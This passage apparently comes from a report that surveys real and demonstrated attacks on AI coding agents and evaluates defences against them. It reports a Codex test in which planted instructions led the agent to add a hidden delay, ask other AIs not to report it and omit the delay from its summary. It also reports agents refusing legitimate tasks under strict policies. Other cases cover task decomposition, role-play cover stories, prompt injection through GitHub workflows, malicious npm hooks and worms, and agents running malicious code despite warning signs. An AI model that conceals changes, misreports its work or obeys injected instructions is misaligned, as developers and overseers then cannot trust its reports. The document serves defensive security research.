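The attackers chose the targets and built their own software around Claude Code. This software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. It also tracked the overall attack, controlled when each phase started and combined the results. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents had no information about the wider purpose.

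DecompBench later used a similar arrangement, with a new conversation for each subtask. But in the real campaign, some steps looked suspicious on their own. In one database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and created a hidden account for later use. Those steps are easier to accept from someone testing a network with permission, and the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, but the published account doesn't show whether the cover story or the decomposition mattered more.

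Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

The full report gives working times for two operations:

| Operation | Claude | Human operator |
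|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these examples, people contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time, not counting the work of choosing targets and building the software. The full report also puts the human share at 10–20% of total effort. Anthropic says it based the 80–90% estimate on request volumes and activity patterns, but it doesn't publish the calculation.

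The speed of the attack doesn't show how many decisions Claude made. Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could type that fast, but the attackers' software could send requests automatically.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. Most of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions failed, although Anthropic doesn't say how many failed because of Claude's errors.

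### What outside experts questioned

The most useful criticism is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that attackers leave behind. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made this criticism, as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports, and so did a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Other organisations could use such traces to search their own networks for the same activity. Without them, readers have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

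Dan Tentler of Phobos Group doubted that the attackers could have got so much cooperation from models that often refuse other users, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Agents in DecompBench refused far fewer tasks when the tasks were split, so attackers who split their work could have got much more help than people who asked openly. This partly answers Tentler's objection and makes Anthropic's account plausible, but doesn't confirm it.

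*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the view of other experts that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than older hacking tools. Anthropic's account is partly consistent with this, since it describes human approval at each escalation and the use of mostly common open-source tools. The dispute is about how much Claude did between those approvals, and the session records would be the best evidence.

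Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking favourable regulation were playing him. Anthropic may benefit from making its models look powerful, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that the campaign didn't happen. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

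### Packages and worms that use start-up hooks

Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command, called a hook, at the start of every session, for example to set up a project. They read the hook from a settings file, so an attacker who can change that file can make the agent framework run malicious code without involving the model.

Five packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software, used this method. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* dates their discovery to 13 May 2026. Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* reports that two accounts published them within an hour, under names resembling those of real packages. All five contained the same hidden program, which ran when a developer installed the package and again each time Claude Code started a session in that project.

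The Miasma worm, malicious software that spreads itself, followed on 3 June. One branch published 57 malicious npm packages with the trigger hidden in a build file, where scanners that check only installation scripts would miss it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the other branch, which did not use the npm registry. An attacker added a change to five related GitHub repositories and labelled it a routine dependency update, though it updated no dependencies. The change planted a malicious program and configured five developer tools, including Claude Code, to run it automatically.

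The worm can also infect settings already on a developer's machine. Tenable, another security company, reports that Miasma and the related Mini Shai-Hulud worm search the user's home folder for agents' settings files.

*Your Agents Answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Hades, a later variant of the worm, which needs only one stolen GitHub token, a credential that lets software act for a user. The worm uses the token to add configuration files to every repository the victim can change. When another developer opens one of these repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or the editor VS Code, the worm can steal that person's credentials too. Several of the hooks in these files run without asking permission. Hades had reached 73 Microsoft repositories by 10 June, and it can destroy data if the victim revokes the stolen token carelessly.

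Some of the worm's changes had "claude" as their author name. Fogel points out that the attackers forged it, so it is poor evidence that Claude wrote the code.

These cases have better public evidence than the espionage campaign because the attackers put their files in public packages and repositories that others could examine. But the number of packages or repositories doesn't show how many developers opened them or lost credentials.

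Unlike most attacks in the experiments, the hooks don't need to persuade a model, so training it to refuse harmful requests can't stop them. As in MOSAIC's command chains, a routine action such as opening a project becomes harmful because of a file that someone planted earlier. The worm could spread through VS Code too, so coding agents gave an existing type of attack another way to run.

### Real instructions aimed at agents

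An attack on Cline, a coding agent, depended on misleading a model. Cline's developers used Claude to answer bug reports through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. Willison (2026) explains that Claude received the title of each new report and had permission to run commands, so anyone who opened a report could put instructions for Claude in its title.

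Khan's *Clinejection* explains how control of this minor job could lead to control of more important ones. Jobs on a project's main branch share a cache of files that speeds up later runs, so the bug-report job could leave a malicious file there for a later job with more valuable credentials. Khan reports that Cline's production release credentials were stolen, a real case of the staged danger that the laboratory studies describe.

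In a simpler case, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. This one-shot prompt injection was probably easier to catch because the whole harmful request was in one place.

### A repository that fetches its malicious code later

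Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated how a project can lead an agent to malicious code that isn't in the project's files. Mozilla's warning about packages designed to fail comes from this demonstration. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asks Claude Code to get a new project running.

Claude Code installs the project's package, which fails to start and displays an error message with the command needed to initialise it. The agent runs that command, which starts a script. The script retrieves a supposed configuration value from the domain name system (DNS) and executes it. The value contains the attacker's code, which gives the attacker control of the developer's account on the machine. The attacker can later change the code without changing the repository.

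The repository contains a script that downloads text and runs it, and a reviewer could object to that without knowing what the text will be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they say that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack, because the final code never appears in the repository. A person who followed the same setup instructions would also be attacked. The agent adds to the danger mainly by making it easy to run a project without reading its scripts.

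The demonstration shows that the chain can work, but Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and don't name the model they used.

### A security review that runs the malicious program

In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute tested coding agents on checking software for security problems. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in modes where a classifier decides whether an action needs human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates the report to 8 July.

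The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library. The documentation recommended a security-checking script that started a malicious program. A harmless source file with a matching name made the program look like an ordinary checking tool. When the user asked for a security test, the agents examined these files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user.

In some sessions, the models noticed warning signs but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source. Noticing a problem also didn't reliably stop the agent in the CIPR experiments, where warnings often came after the code had run.

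The AI Now Institute developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and found that it worked on the other three models without changes. It reports repeated success but gives no number of attempts or success rate. The test ended once the malicious program ran and did not include an attempt to escape from a sandbox.

The institute concludes that changes to models can't fix the problem, and advises against letting agents process untrusted data if they can run arbitrary code. The demonstration supports caution, but it can't rule out that a future model could resist such attacks. Even to show how well current models resist them, the researchers would need to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, across many projects.

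### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a 2025 test of Codex. NVIDIA's security team created a malicious dependency, a package that another program needs to work. When the package detected that it was running inside Codex, it replaced AGENTS.md, the project rule file that Codex trusts.

The user had asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program. The new instructions told it to insert a five-minute delay instead and not to mention it. Codex left the greeting unchanged, added the delay, and included a comment asking other AI systems not to report the delay. The summary of the proposed change described what the user had requested and omitted the delay.

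A developer who read only the summary would have approved the wrong change. Reading the code would have given them a good chance of spotting the delay, at least in a program this short.

### Agents in GitHub workflows

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for projects exposed to the kind of attack that Cline suffered. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and identified 4,174 in which an outsider could take control of an agent. They also checked 9,154 templates for n8n, a service for automating business tasks, and found eight that were vulnerable.

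Their system, JAW, first determines which event starts the agent, such as a comment on a bug report. It then runs a copy of the workflow to see how the outsider's text reaches the model and what the agent has permission to do. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an attack and revises it after each failure. The researchers used private copies of the projects with fake credentials, so they didn't attack the originals.

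In one example, Google's workflow for Gemini CLI labelled the comment as untrusted and limited the agent to a short list of commands. JAW disguised its request as a bug report and led the agent to find credentials and post them in a public comment, using only permitted commands.

Requiring a maintainer to start the agent doesn't always help. An attacker can hide instructions in parts of a comment that a person won't see, or post a harmless comment and edit it after the maintainer approves it but before the agent reads it.

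The researchers also tested JAW on nine combinations of workflow and model, and it succeeded on all nine, taking between 2.3 and 6 attempts on average. When they withheld the information about how to start the agent, it succeeded on only one. An attacker therefore benefits greatly from studying the particular workflow, which public repositories make possible.

The 4,174 workflows make up 3.7% of the collection. The share is higher among workflows that use agents, because the collection also includes workflows that don't. The findings involve only 15 reusable components, called GitHub Actions, so the 4,174 workflows don't each represent a separate flaw. The 15 include official components for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. Because many projects share these components, fixing one could protect many projects.

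Fendley and colleagues also don't say whether JAW completed a separate attack on each of the 4,174 workflows. They require a working attack before they count a newly discovered flaw, but they define a workflow as "hijackable" if it has three risky properties.

### How the vendors responded

The companies' responses ranged from paying the researchers to declining to make changes. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports further cases from August 2026, involving flaws in workflows that use Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. All three vendors reportedly released safeguards.

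| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| 0DIN's repository | Hall and Engelbrecht record none |
| AI Now Institute's security review | the institute informed Anthropic and OpenAI, though the attack falls outside both companies' disclosure policies, and records no reply |
| NVIDIA's dependency | OpenAI planned no changes |
| *Comment and Control* | seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or other safeguards, with payments from companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic |
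| Flaws reported in August 2026 | Anthropic released several patches, and Google gave its flaw the highest severity score and changed which projects Gemini CLI trusts when no user is present |

One possible reason for the difference is how much access the attacker gains. In *Comment and Control*, a stranger who can only post a comment obtains a project's credentials. In NVIDIA's test, the attacker's code is already running when the agent reads the new instructions.

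In August 2025, seven weeks after NVIDIA reported the problem, OpenAI concluded that the attack added little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. A malicious package could change the program's files directly, without using Codex.

The argument is convincing about access but less so about detection. A package's author has to decide in advance what to change, while an agent can fit the change to a project the author has never seen. The agent can also give the reviewer a misleading description of the change. Researchers could measure this added risk by inserting the same harmful changes directly through a package and through an agent misled by the package, then comparing how often reviewers notice them.

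The 2026 worms are some evidence that attackers see a benefit in changing agents' files even when they already have other access. But those worms mostly used hooks that run code, so they don't show that misleading instructions like NVIDIA's would be equally useful.

### How often do these attacks happen?

Researchers can't calculate an attack rate from these cases. They would need to know how many attacks took place and how many sessions or projects could have been attacked, but published reports include only attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

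If $N$ attacks take place, someone detects each with probability $d$, and the finder publishes a detected attack with probability $r$, the expected number of published cases is

$$N \times d \times r.$$

For example, five published cases would suggest about ten attacks if half of all attacks became public, but about 500 if only 1% did. Nobody has good estimates of $d$ or $r$. Workflow-level attacks may be especially likely to go undetected, because their individual steps look like normal work.

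The available counts also measure different things, so adding them together would be meaningless. Anthropic counted organisations under attack, SafeDep counted malicious packages, and Fogel counted repositories that a worm reached. Fendley and colleagues counted workflows that someone could attack, not actual attacks.

Lists of incidents can mix real attacks with demonstrations. For example, the OECD's public incident monitor has an entry on the 0DIN test, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The entry's full heading refers to compromised developer machines, but its AI-generated summary describes the attack as a demonstration by researchers. Someone counting attacks by their headings could mistake this test for a criminal attack.

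Attacks by operators are particularly hard to count from outside. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but it can only see how people use Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no records with a model provider.

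## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

To compare defences, a defender needs to know what share of attacks still succeed under each one and what share of legitimate work the agent still completes, but not how common attacks are. In one test, strict rules in the system prompt cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 6%, but the agent completed only 61% of similar legitimate tasks. Other defences monitor the whole session or limit what the agent can access. Several of these work much better against an outsider than against a malicious operator.

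### Warnings and rules in the prompt

Adding text to the system prompt is the easiest defence to deploy, because it needs no retraining or new software. *CARI* tested two versions against its malicious error messages. The first was a generic warning that command output and test failures may contain unsafe instructions. The second was an explicit policy that prohibited six kinds of action, such as reading secrets, changing permissions and deleting logs, no matter how an error message justified them.

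The researchers paired each of the ten attacks with a legitimate task that arrived through the same kind of failing test. For example, one attack added the attacker's login key to a machine, and the paired task added the project's own deployment key. The researchers ran each model on every attack and every legitimate task 15 times under each safeguard.

| Safeguard and model | Attacks succeed | Legitimate tasks completed | Gap |
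|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% | 5.3 points |
| Warning, GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% | 22.7 points |
| Policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% | 54.7 points |
| Policy, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 points |

The gap in the last column would be zero if the agent treated attacks and legitimate tasks alike. The policy widened it for Claude but narrowed it for GPT-5.4-mini, where the main effect was that the model carried out fewer attacks and fewer legitimate tasks. Under the policy, GPT-5.4-mini deleted its own history in 8 of 15 attacks, yet it never completed the legitimate task of deleting stale cache files.

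The warning is also less useful for GPT-5.4-mini than its modest effect suggests. Without a safeguard, attacks on this model in the Python application succeeded 84.7% of the time, and the warning lowered that rate by about 19 points. Two attacks account for over four-fifths of the drop, and one of them installs a malicious package. With the warning, the agent never installed either the malicious package or the legitimate one.

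The policy worked best against the attack that traps an agent in a hundred retries. The attack failed against both models, and both completed the matching legitimate task every time. A rule can prohibit endless repetition while still allowing a single rebuild. Adding a login key is harder to regulate, because the action is the same whether the key belongs to the project or to an attacker. Under the policy, both models refused or failed to add the key in every trial, including when it belonged to the project.

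The 6% figure may be optimistic because the researchers wrote the policy with the attacks in mind. The 39% loss of legitimate work applies only to tasks chosen to resemble attacks. If such tasks made up 5% of a developer's work and the policy affected nothing else, Claude would fail about 2% of all tasks ($0.05 \times 0.393$).

### Prompts against a persistent operator

In STAC the operator is the attacker and can try again after a refusal. Li, He and colleagues tested five defences that work through the system prompt:

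- **Spotlighting** replaces the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the model can tell it from system instructions.
- **Failure modes** lists ten ways in which agents cause harm and tells the agent to avoid them.
- **Summarisation** has the agent summarise what the user has been trying to achieve over the whole conversation.
- **Reasoning** has the agent weigh harms against benefits for everyone affected before each tool call.
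- **ToolShield** adds safety lessons drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments.

The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4.1 had succeeded after one live turn and after three.

| Defence | Success after one turn | Success after three turns | Refusals on the third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% | 0.2% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% | 1.7% |
| Failure modes | 85.1% | 93.2% | 2.5% |
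| Summarisation | 79.3% | 87.0% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 86.7% | 5.8% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% | 8.3% |

The reasoning prompt looks best after one turn but loses most of its benefit after three. The agent refused 29.8% of attacks on the first turn, and the attacker then rephrased the request. A framework that ended the session at the first refusal would have kept the final attack success rate at about 70% or less, but it would also end a legitimate user's session whenever the agent refused by mistake.

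Spotlighting, which separates a user's text from system instructions, was unlikely to help against STAC because the user's requests look routine and the agent is supposed to follow them.

With the first four defences, attacks on three other models still succeeded 74.3% to 92.5% of the time after three turns, compared with 91.3% to 94.0% without a defence. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because something else probably differed between the runs. The judge rated 2.3% to 3.9% of the attacker's first live prompts as harmful in the defended runs, but only about 0.5% in the undefended ones. The defences shouldn't affect that prompt, since the attacker writes it before the agent has responded.

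Li, He and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact text of the defence prompt and told it to get around it. The attack success rate then fell by 7 to 10 points, because the attacker switched to hypothetical or academic framings that made the agent suspicious. The drop shows that this attacker used the information badly, not that a defender can safely publish the prompt, since an attacker who knows the prompt can always ignore it and do as well as one who doesn't.

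The reasoning prompt also requires the agent to write a short analysis before calling tools, and this extra work adds up over a long session.

### ToolShield's rehearsals

Li, Yu and colleagues built ToolShield alongside MT-AgentRisk. Before an agent starts using a new tool, it reads the tool's documentation and creates test cases in which the tool could do harm, alone or together with other tools. It runs these cases in a sandbox, reviews the results and writes short safety lessons, which the framework then includes in the agent's context during real work.

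ToolShield lowered the success rate of MT-AgentRisk's multi-turn attacks by an average of 30 percentage points across six models. The largest drop was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 22%, and the smallest was 18.6 points. Lessons written from the documentation alone, without the rehearsal, helped less. LlamaFirewall, which checks both prompts and the agent's execution, lowered the success rate by only 3%.

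ToolShield had little effect on ordinary work. Claude completed 95.3% of 170 harmless tasks without it and 94.1% with it, and refused none in either case. With no refusals in 170 tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. Li, Yu and colleagues also had a language model look for overcautious lessons and write harmless tasks that might trigger them, and found no mistaken refusals. CARI's paired tasks would be a harder test because each one closely resembles an attack.

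Each lesson cost between $0.16 and $1.06 to write in the main cost comparison. Other models can reuse the lessons, so an organisation needn't repeat the whole process for each model.

ToolShield did much worse against STAC. It lowered the attack's final success rate by only 15 percentage points, even though it had learned from attacks in the same environments. STAC's attacker writes requests that look more innocent, begins with an invented history of cooperation and gets three tries. A defence that teaches an agent to recognise dangerous uses of tools has fewer signs of danger to detect when the last step looks like routine tidying.

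In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, ToolShield lowered the average attack success rate on six open models from 84% to 55%. The paper's own defence, DART, lowered it to 25%. DART intervenes only when a session starts to drift, and it tells the agent which earlier context contributed to the drift. Its utility score was lower, at 85% compared with 91% for ToolShield.

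Whether DART's extra protection is worth six points of utility depends on how rare attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are attacks, $L$ the damage from a successful attack and $c$ the cost of a failed ordinary task. If the utility score measures completed tasks, DART is the better choice when

$$\pi \times 0.30 \times L > (1 - \pi) \times 0.06 \times c.$$

If one session in 10,000 is an attack, $L$ has to be about 2,000 times $c$. The loss from a stolen customer database could easily exceed that, but the loss from a misplaced file would not. Because the paper defines success loosely, the true difference in damage prevented could be larger or smaller than 30 points.

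### Checking written files and whole sessions

Prompt defences still rely on the agent to judge its own work. A separate check can read what the agent writes and does. Kumar and Maple propose three such checks but test none of them:

- inspect the files, scripts and data that the agent produces
- look for harm across the whole session instead of in each turn
- treat it as a warning sign when a user justifies sensitive content by the need to improve a score

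A file check has a good chance of catching the Copilot attack, but files from real safety research can look very similar, and Kumar and Maple say that how to avoid flagging that work is still an unsolved problem. To measure the trade-off, researchers could run a scanner on the 816 harmful answers and on files from real safety projects, then count how many it flags in each set.

File checks are weaker when the harm depends on facts outside the file. For example, a forged audit entry can look exactly like a genuine one. The remark about a score is also a weak signal, because machine-learning engineers routinely ask for better scores. It is informative only when the requested content is already sensitive.

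Session-level monitors have had mixed results. Pramod and colleagues' full-history monitor caught nearly all the simulated attacks, while the guard models in AgentHazard missed most attacks even when given all the instructions. Only Pramod and colleagues' monitor was also given the agent's side of the conversation, but the attacks differed too, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference in detection rates.

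In long sessions, a monitor has to read or store a lot of information. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes two systems that address this problem. MAGE keeps a separate memory of safety-related information and consults it before the agent acts, and TRACE compresses a long trajectory into a numerical form for a later safety check. Either kind of summary can fail if it drops an early step that seemed unimportant.

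### Keeping a history for each user

An operator who knows about session monitors can spread the task over several sessions. A provider can respond by keeping a history for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on split-up questions about biology and cybersecurity in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Their test did not involve coding agents, but it posed the same problem of tracking a user's requests across sessions.

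The simplest version of this defence reads only a user's most recent queries. An attacker can defeat it by asking enough harmless questions between the harmful ones that it no longer reads the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues therefore keep the 30 most suspicious-looking queries, however old they are. A guard model scores each query as it arrives, and a language model reads the stored queries together as a second check. If the second check finds misuse, the provider blocks the user's later requests.

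When Llama 3 70B did the final scoring, using user histories instead of single queries raised the chance of scoring a random harmful case above a random harmless one from 71% to 86%. With a guard model trained on these attacks, the chance rose only from 76% to 79%. A more capable model seems to make better use of the history.

The next table shows each method's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, when it is set to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The left column shows how heavily the attacker diluted the harmful queries with harmless ones.

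| Harmful share of the attacker's queries | Precision, one query at a time | Precision, stored suspicious queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Dilution makes the single-query check ineffective but hardly affects the check that uses stored history. Even so, more than four in five of the history check's flags are wrong, so blocking every flagged user would block four to seven innocent people for each attacker. The ratio would be worse for a provider with a smaller share of attackers among its users. The method is better suited to choosing cases for human review.

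It also relies on harmful queries looking slightly more suspicious than harmless ones. If an attacker disguised them perfectly, the system would in effect store 30 queries at random. If six of 400 queries were pieces of an attack, it would keep $6 \times 30/400 = 0.45$ of them on average, and the final reader would see at most one about 93% of the time.

An attacker can defeat a per-user history more simply by using separate accounts. If each of six subtasks goes to a different account, a check on any one history still covers only a single step. Using separate providers makes the attack even harder to detect, because even a company with perfect identity checks would have no record of what the same person asked another provider.

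Brown and colleagues point out that using extra accounts creates work and risk for the attacker. Each account may need its own payment method or proof of identity, and switching between accounts can look suspicious. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to open, but every honest customer would have to go through them too.

With coding agents, a company can also organise the history by workspace instead of by user. If six accounts change the same repository, the repository records all their changes, whichever models wrote them. This helps a company that owns the workspace, but not a model provider when the attacker owns the workspace.

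### Limiting what outside text can cause

Some designs restrict what outside text can make the agent do, whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack. *CARI* mentions three such designs among its possible defences but tests none. CaMeL separates control from data, FIDES attaches security labels to data as it moves, and Progent sets privileges for each tool.

Suppose again that an employee asks for a report on the customer table, and an attacker has planted a line in a project file telling the agent to upload the export. In CaMeL, a model given only the employee's request writes the plan: query the table, calculate the totals, save the report. A separate model without tools reads any untrusted text. The planted line can make that second model return a wrong value, but it can't add an upload to a plan that is already complete.

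FIDES works on the data instead. In a simplified version, each item $x$ has two labels. $C(x) = 1$ if it contains confidential data, and $U(x) = 1$ if untrusted text influenced it. Anything the agent makes from items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ inherits the stricter label in each case:

$$C(y) = \max_i C(x_i), \qquad U(y) = \max_i U(x_i).$$

| Item | Confidential ($C$) | Untrusted influence ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
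| Rows from the customer table | 1 | 0 |
| Project file with the planted line | 0 | 1 |
| Export made from the rows | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed archive of the export | 1 | 0 |
| Upload address from the project file | 0 | 1 |

The company could allow an upload outside its network only if the contents have $C = 0$ and the address has $U = 0$. This upload meets neither condition. The archive's label shows that the contents came from the customer table, but its name does not.

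A Progent rule could stop the same upload more bluntly by letting the upload tool send files only to the company's own addresses. The rule would not depend on what the archive contains or who suggested sending it.

If the employee is the attacker and supplies the upload address herself, CaMeL includes the upload in the plan because it trusts her request. The address has $U = 0$ for the same reason. Protections against untrusted text therefore do not stop this attack.

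The confidentiality label and the Progent rule can still stop her, but only if the company sets them and she can't change them. An operator who runs the agent on their own machine can usually change everything. These rules also don't apply to the attack in the Copilot study, where the agent wrote harmful text into a local file and didn't send protected data anywhere.

The main drawback for coding agents is that they often have to act on outside text, such as error messages, so they can't fully plan a repair beforehand. If the rules let error messages influence installations, some of CARI's attacks can still succeed. If the rules forbid this, the agent has to stop and ask, or fail at part of its job.

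*CARI* suggests a middle course, letting a component's feedback influence only actions within that component's authority. A message from the backend service could change how the agent calls that service, but not the developer's login keys or file permissions. Someone would have to define these limits for every component, and the limits would block some genuine repairs.

Labels also have to carry over when ordinary programs process the data. When an agent compresses a file from the command line, the compression program doesn't support labels, so the framework has to track the output itself. MOSAIC's command chains would be a demanding test of this tracking.

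### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A company can also limit the damage without judging anyone's intent, by restricting what the agent can reach.

| Measure | What it can stop | What can still get through | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without personal files | theft of the developer's SSH key | a forged record in a database the agent may edit | deployments that need the key require an exception |
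| List of permitted network addresses | an upload to an unknown server | secrets sent through a permitted service | someone has to add new services and package sources |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | later use of a stolen token | misuse during the same session | long jobs have to renew their access |

How much a sandbox helps depends on what it covers. Codex's doesn't cover tools from outside servers, so an attacker who controls such a server may not need to break out of the sandbox.

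Network limits have a similar gap. CARI's attacks present sending a secret as part of test setup. If the address belongs to the service under test, the agent needs access to it for its legitimate task, so the list of allowed addresses has to include it. In *Comment and Control*, the agent leaked credentials in a public comment using only permitted commands. A defender therefore has to control what the agent can read as well as where it can send data, because an agent can't leak an SSH key it can't read.

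Short-lived credentials help mostly after the session ends. A token stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half that life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Automated malware can do a lot in 30 minutes, so a token's scope matters as much as its lifetime. The Hades worm used one stolen token to reach every repository its victim could change. If the token had worked for only one repository, that theft would have exposed only that repository.

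### Human approval

Approving every edit and command takes time. If a task involves 200 commands and each takes ten seconds to read, the user spends about 33 minutes on approvals. A tired user also tends to approve whatever looks routine, which includes every step of a workflow-level attack.

Exempting the command that runs the tests from human approval would mean fewer approvals, but running the tests was the riskiest task in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Letting a classifier decide which actions need approval also saves time, but it didn't stop the AI Now Institute's malicious program in Claude Code or Codex.

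Asking users for approval less often, but with better information, may work better. A framework could interrupt the user only when a command would send data outside the company or change permissions, and show where the data and the instruction came from. The employee could easily approve "Upload archive.zip?", but she would be much more likely to stop if the prompt showed that the archive contains customer records and that the address came from a project file.

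None of this restrains an operator who approves their own requests. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers themselves approved the major steps. If an employee might misuse an agent, someone else, such as the owner of the customer database, has to give the approval. This takes up that person's time, so a company would probably reserve such approvals for its most sensitive data.
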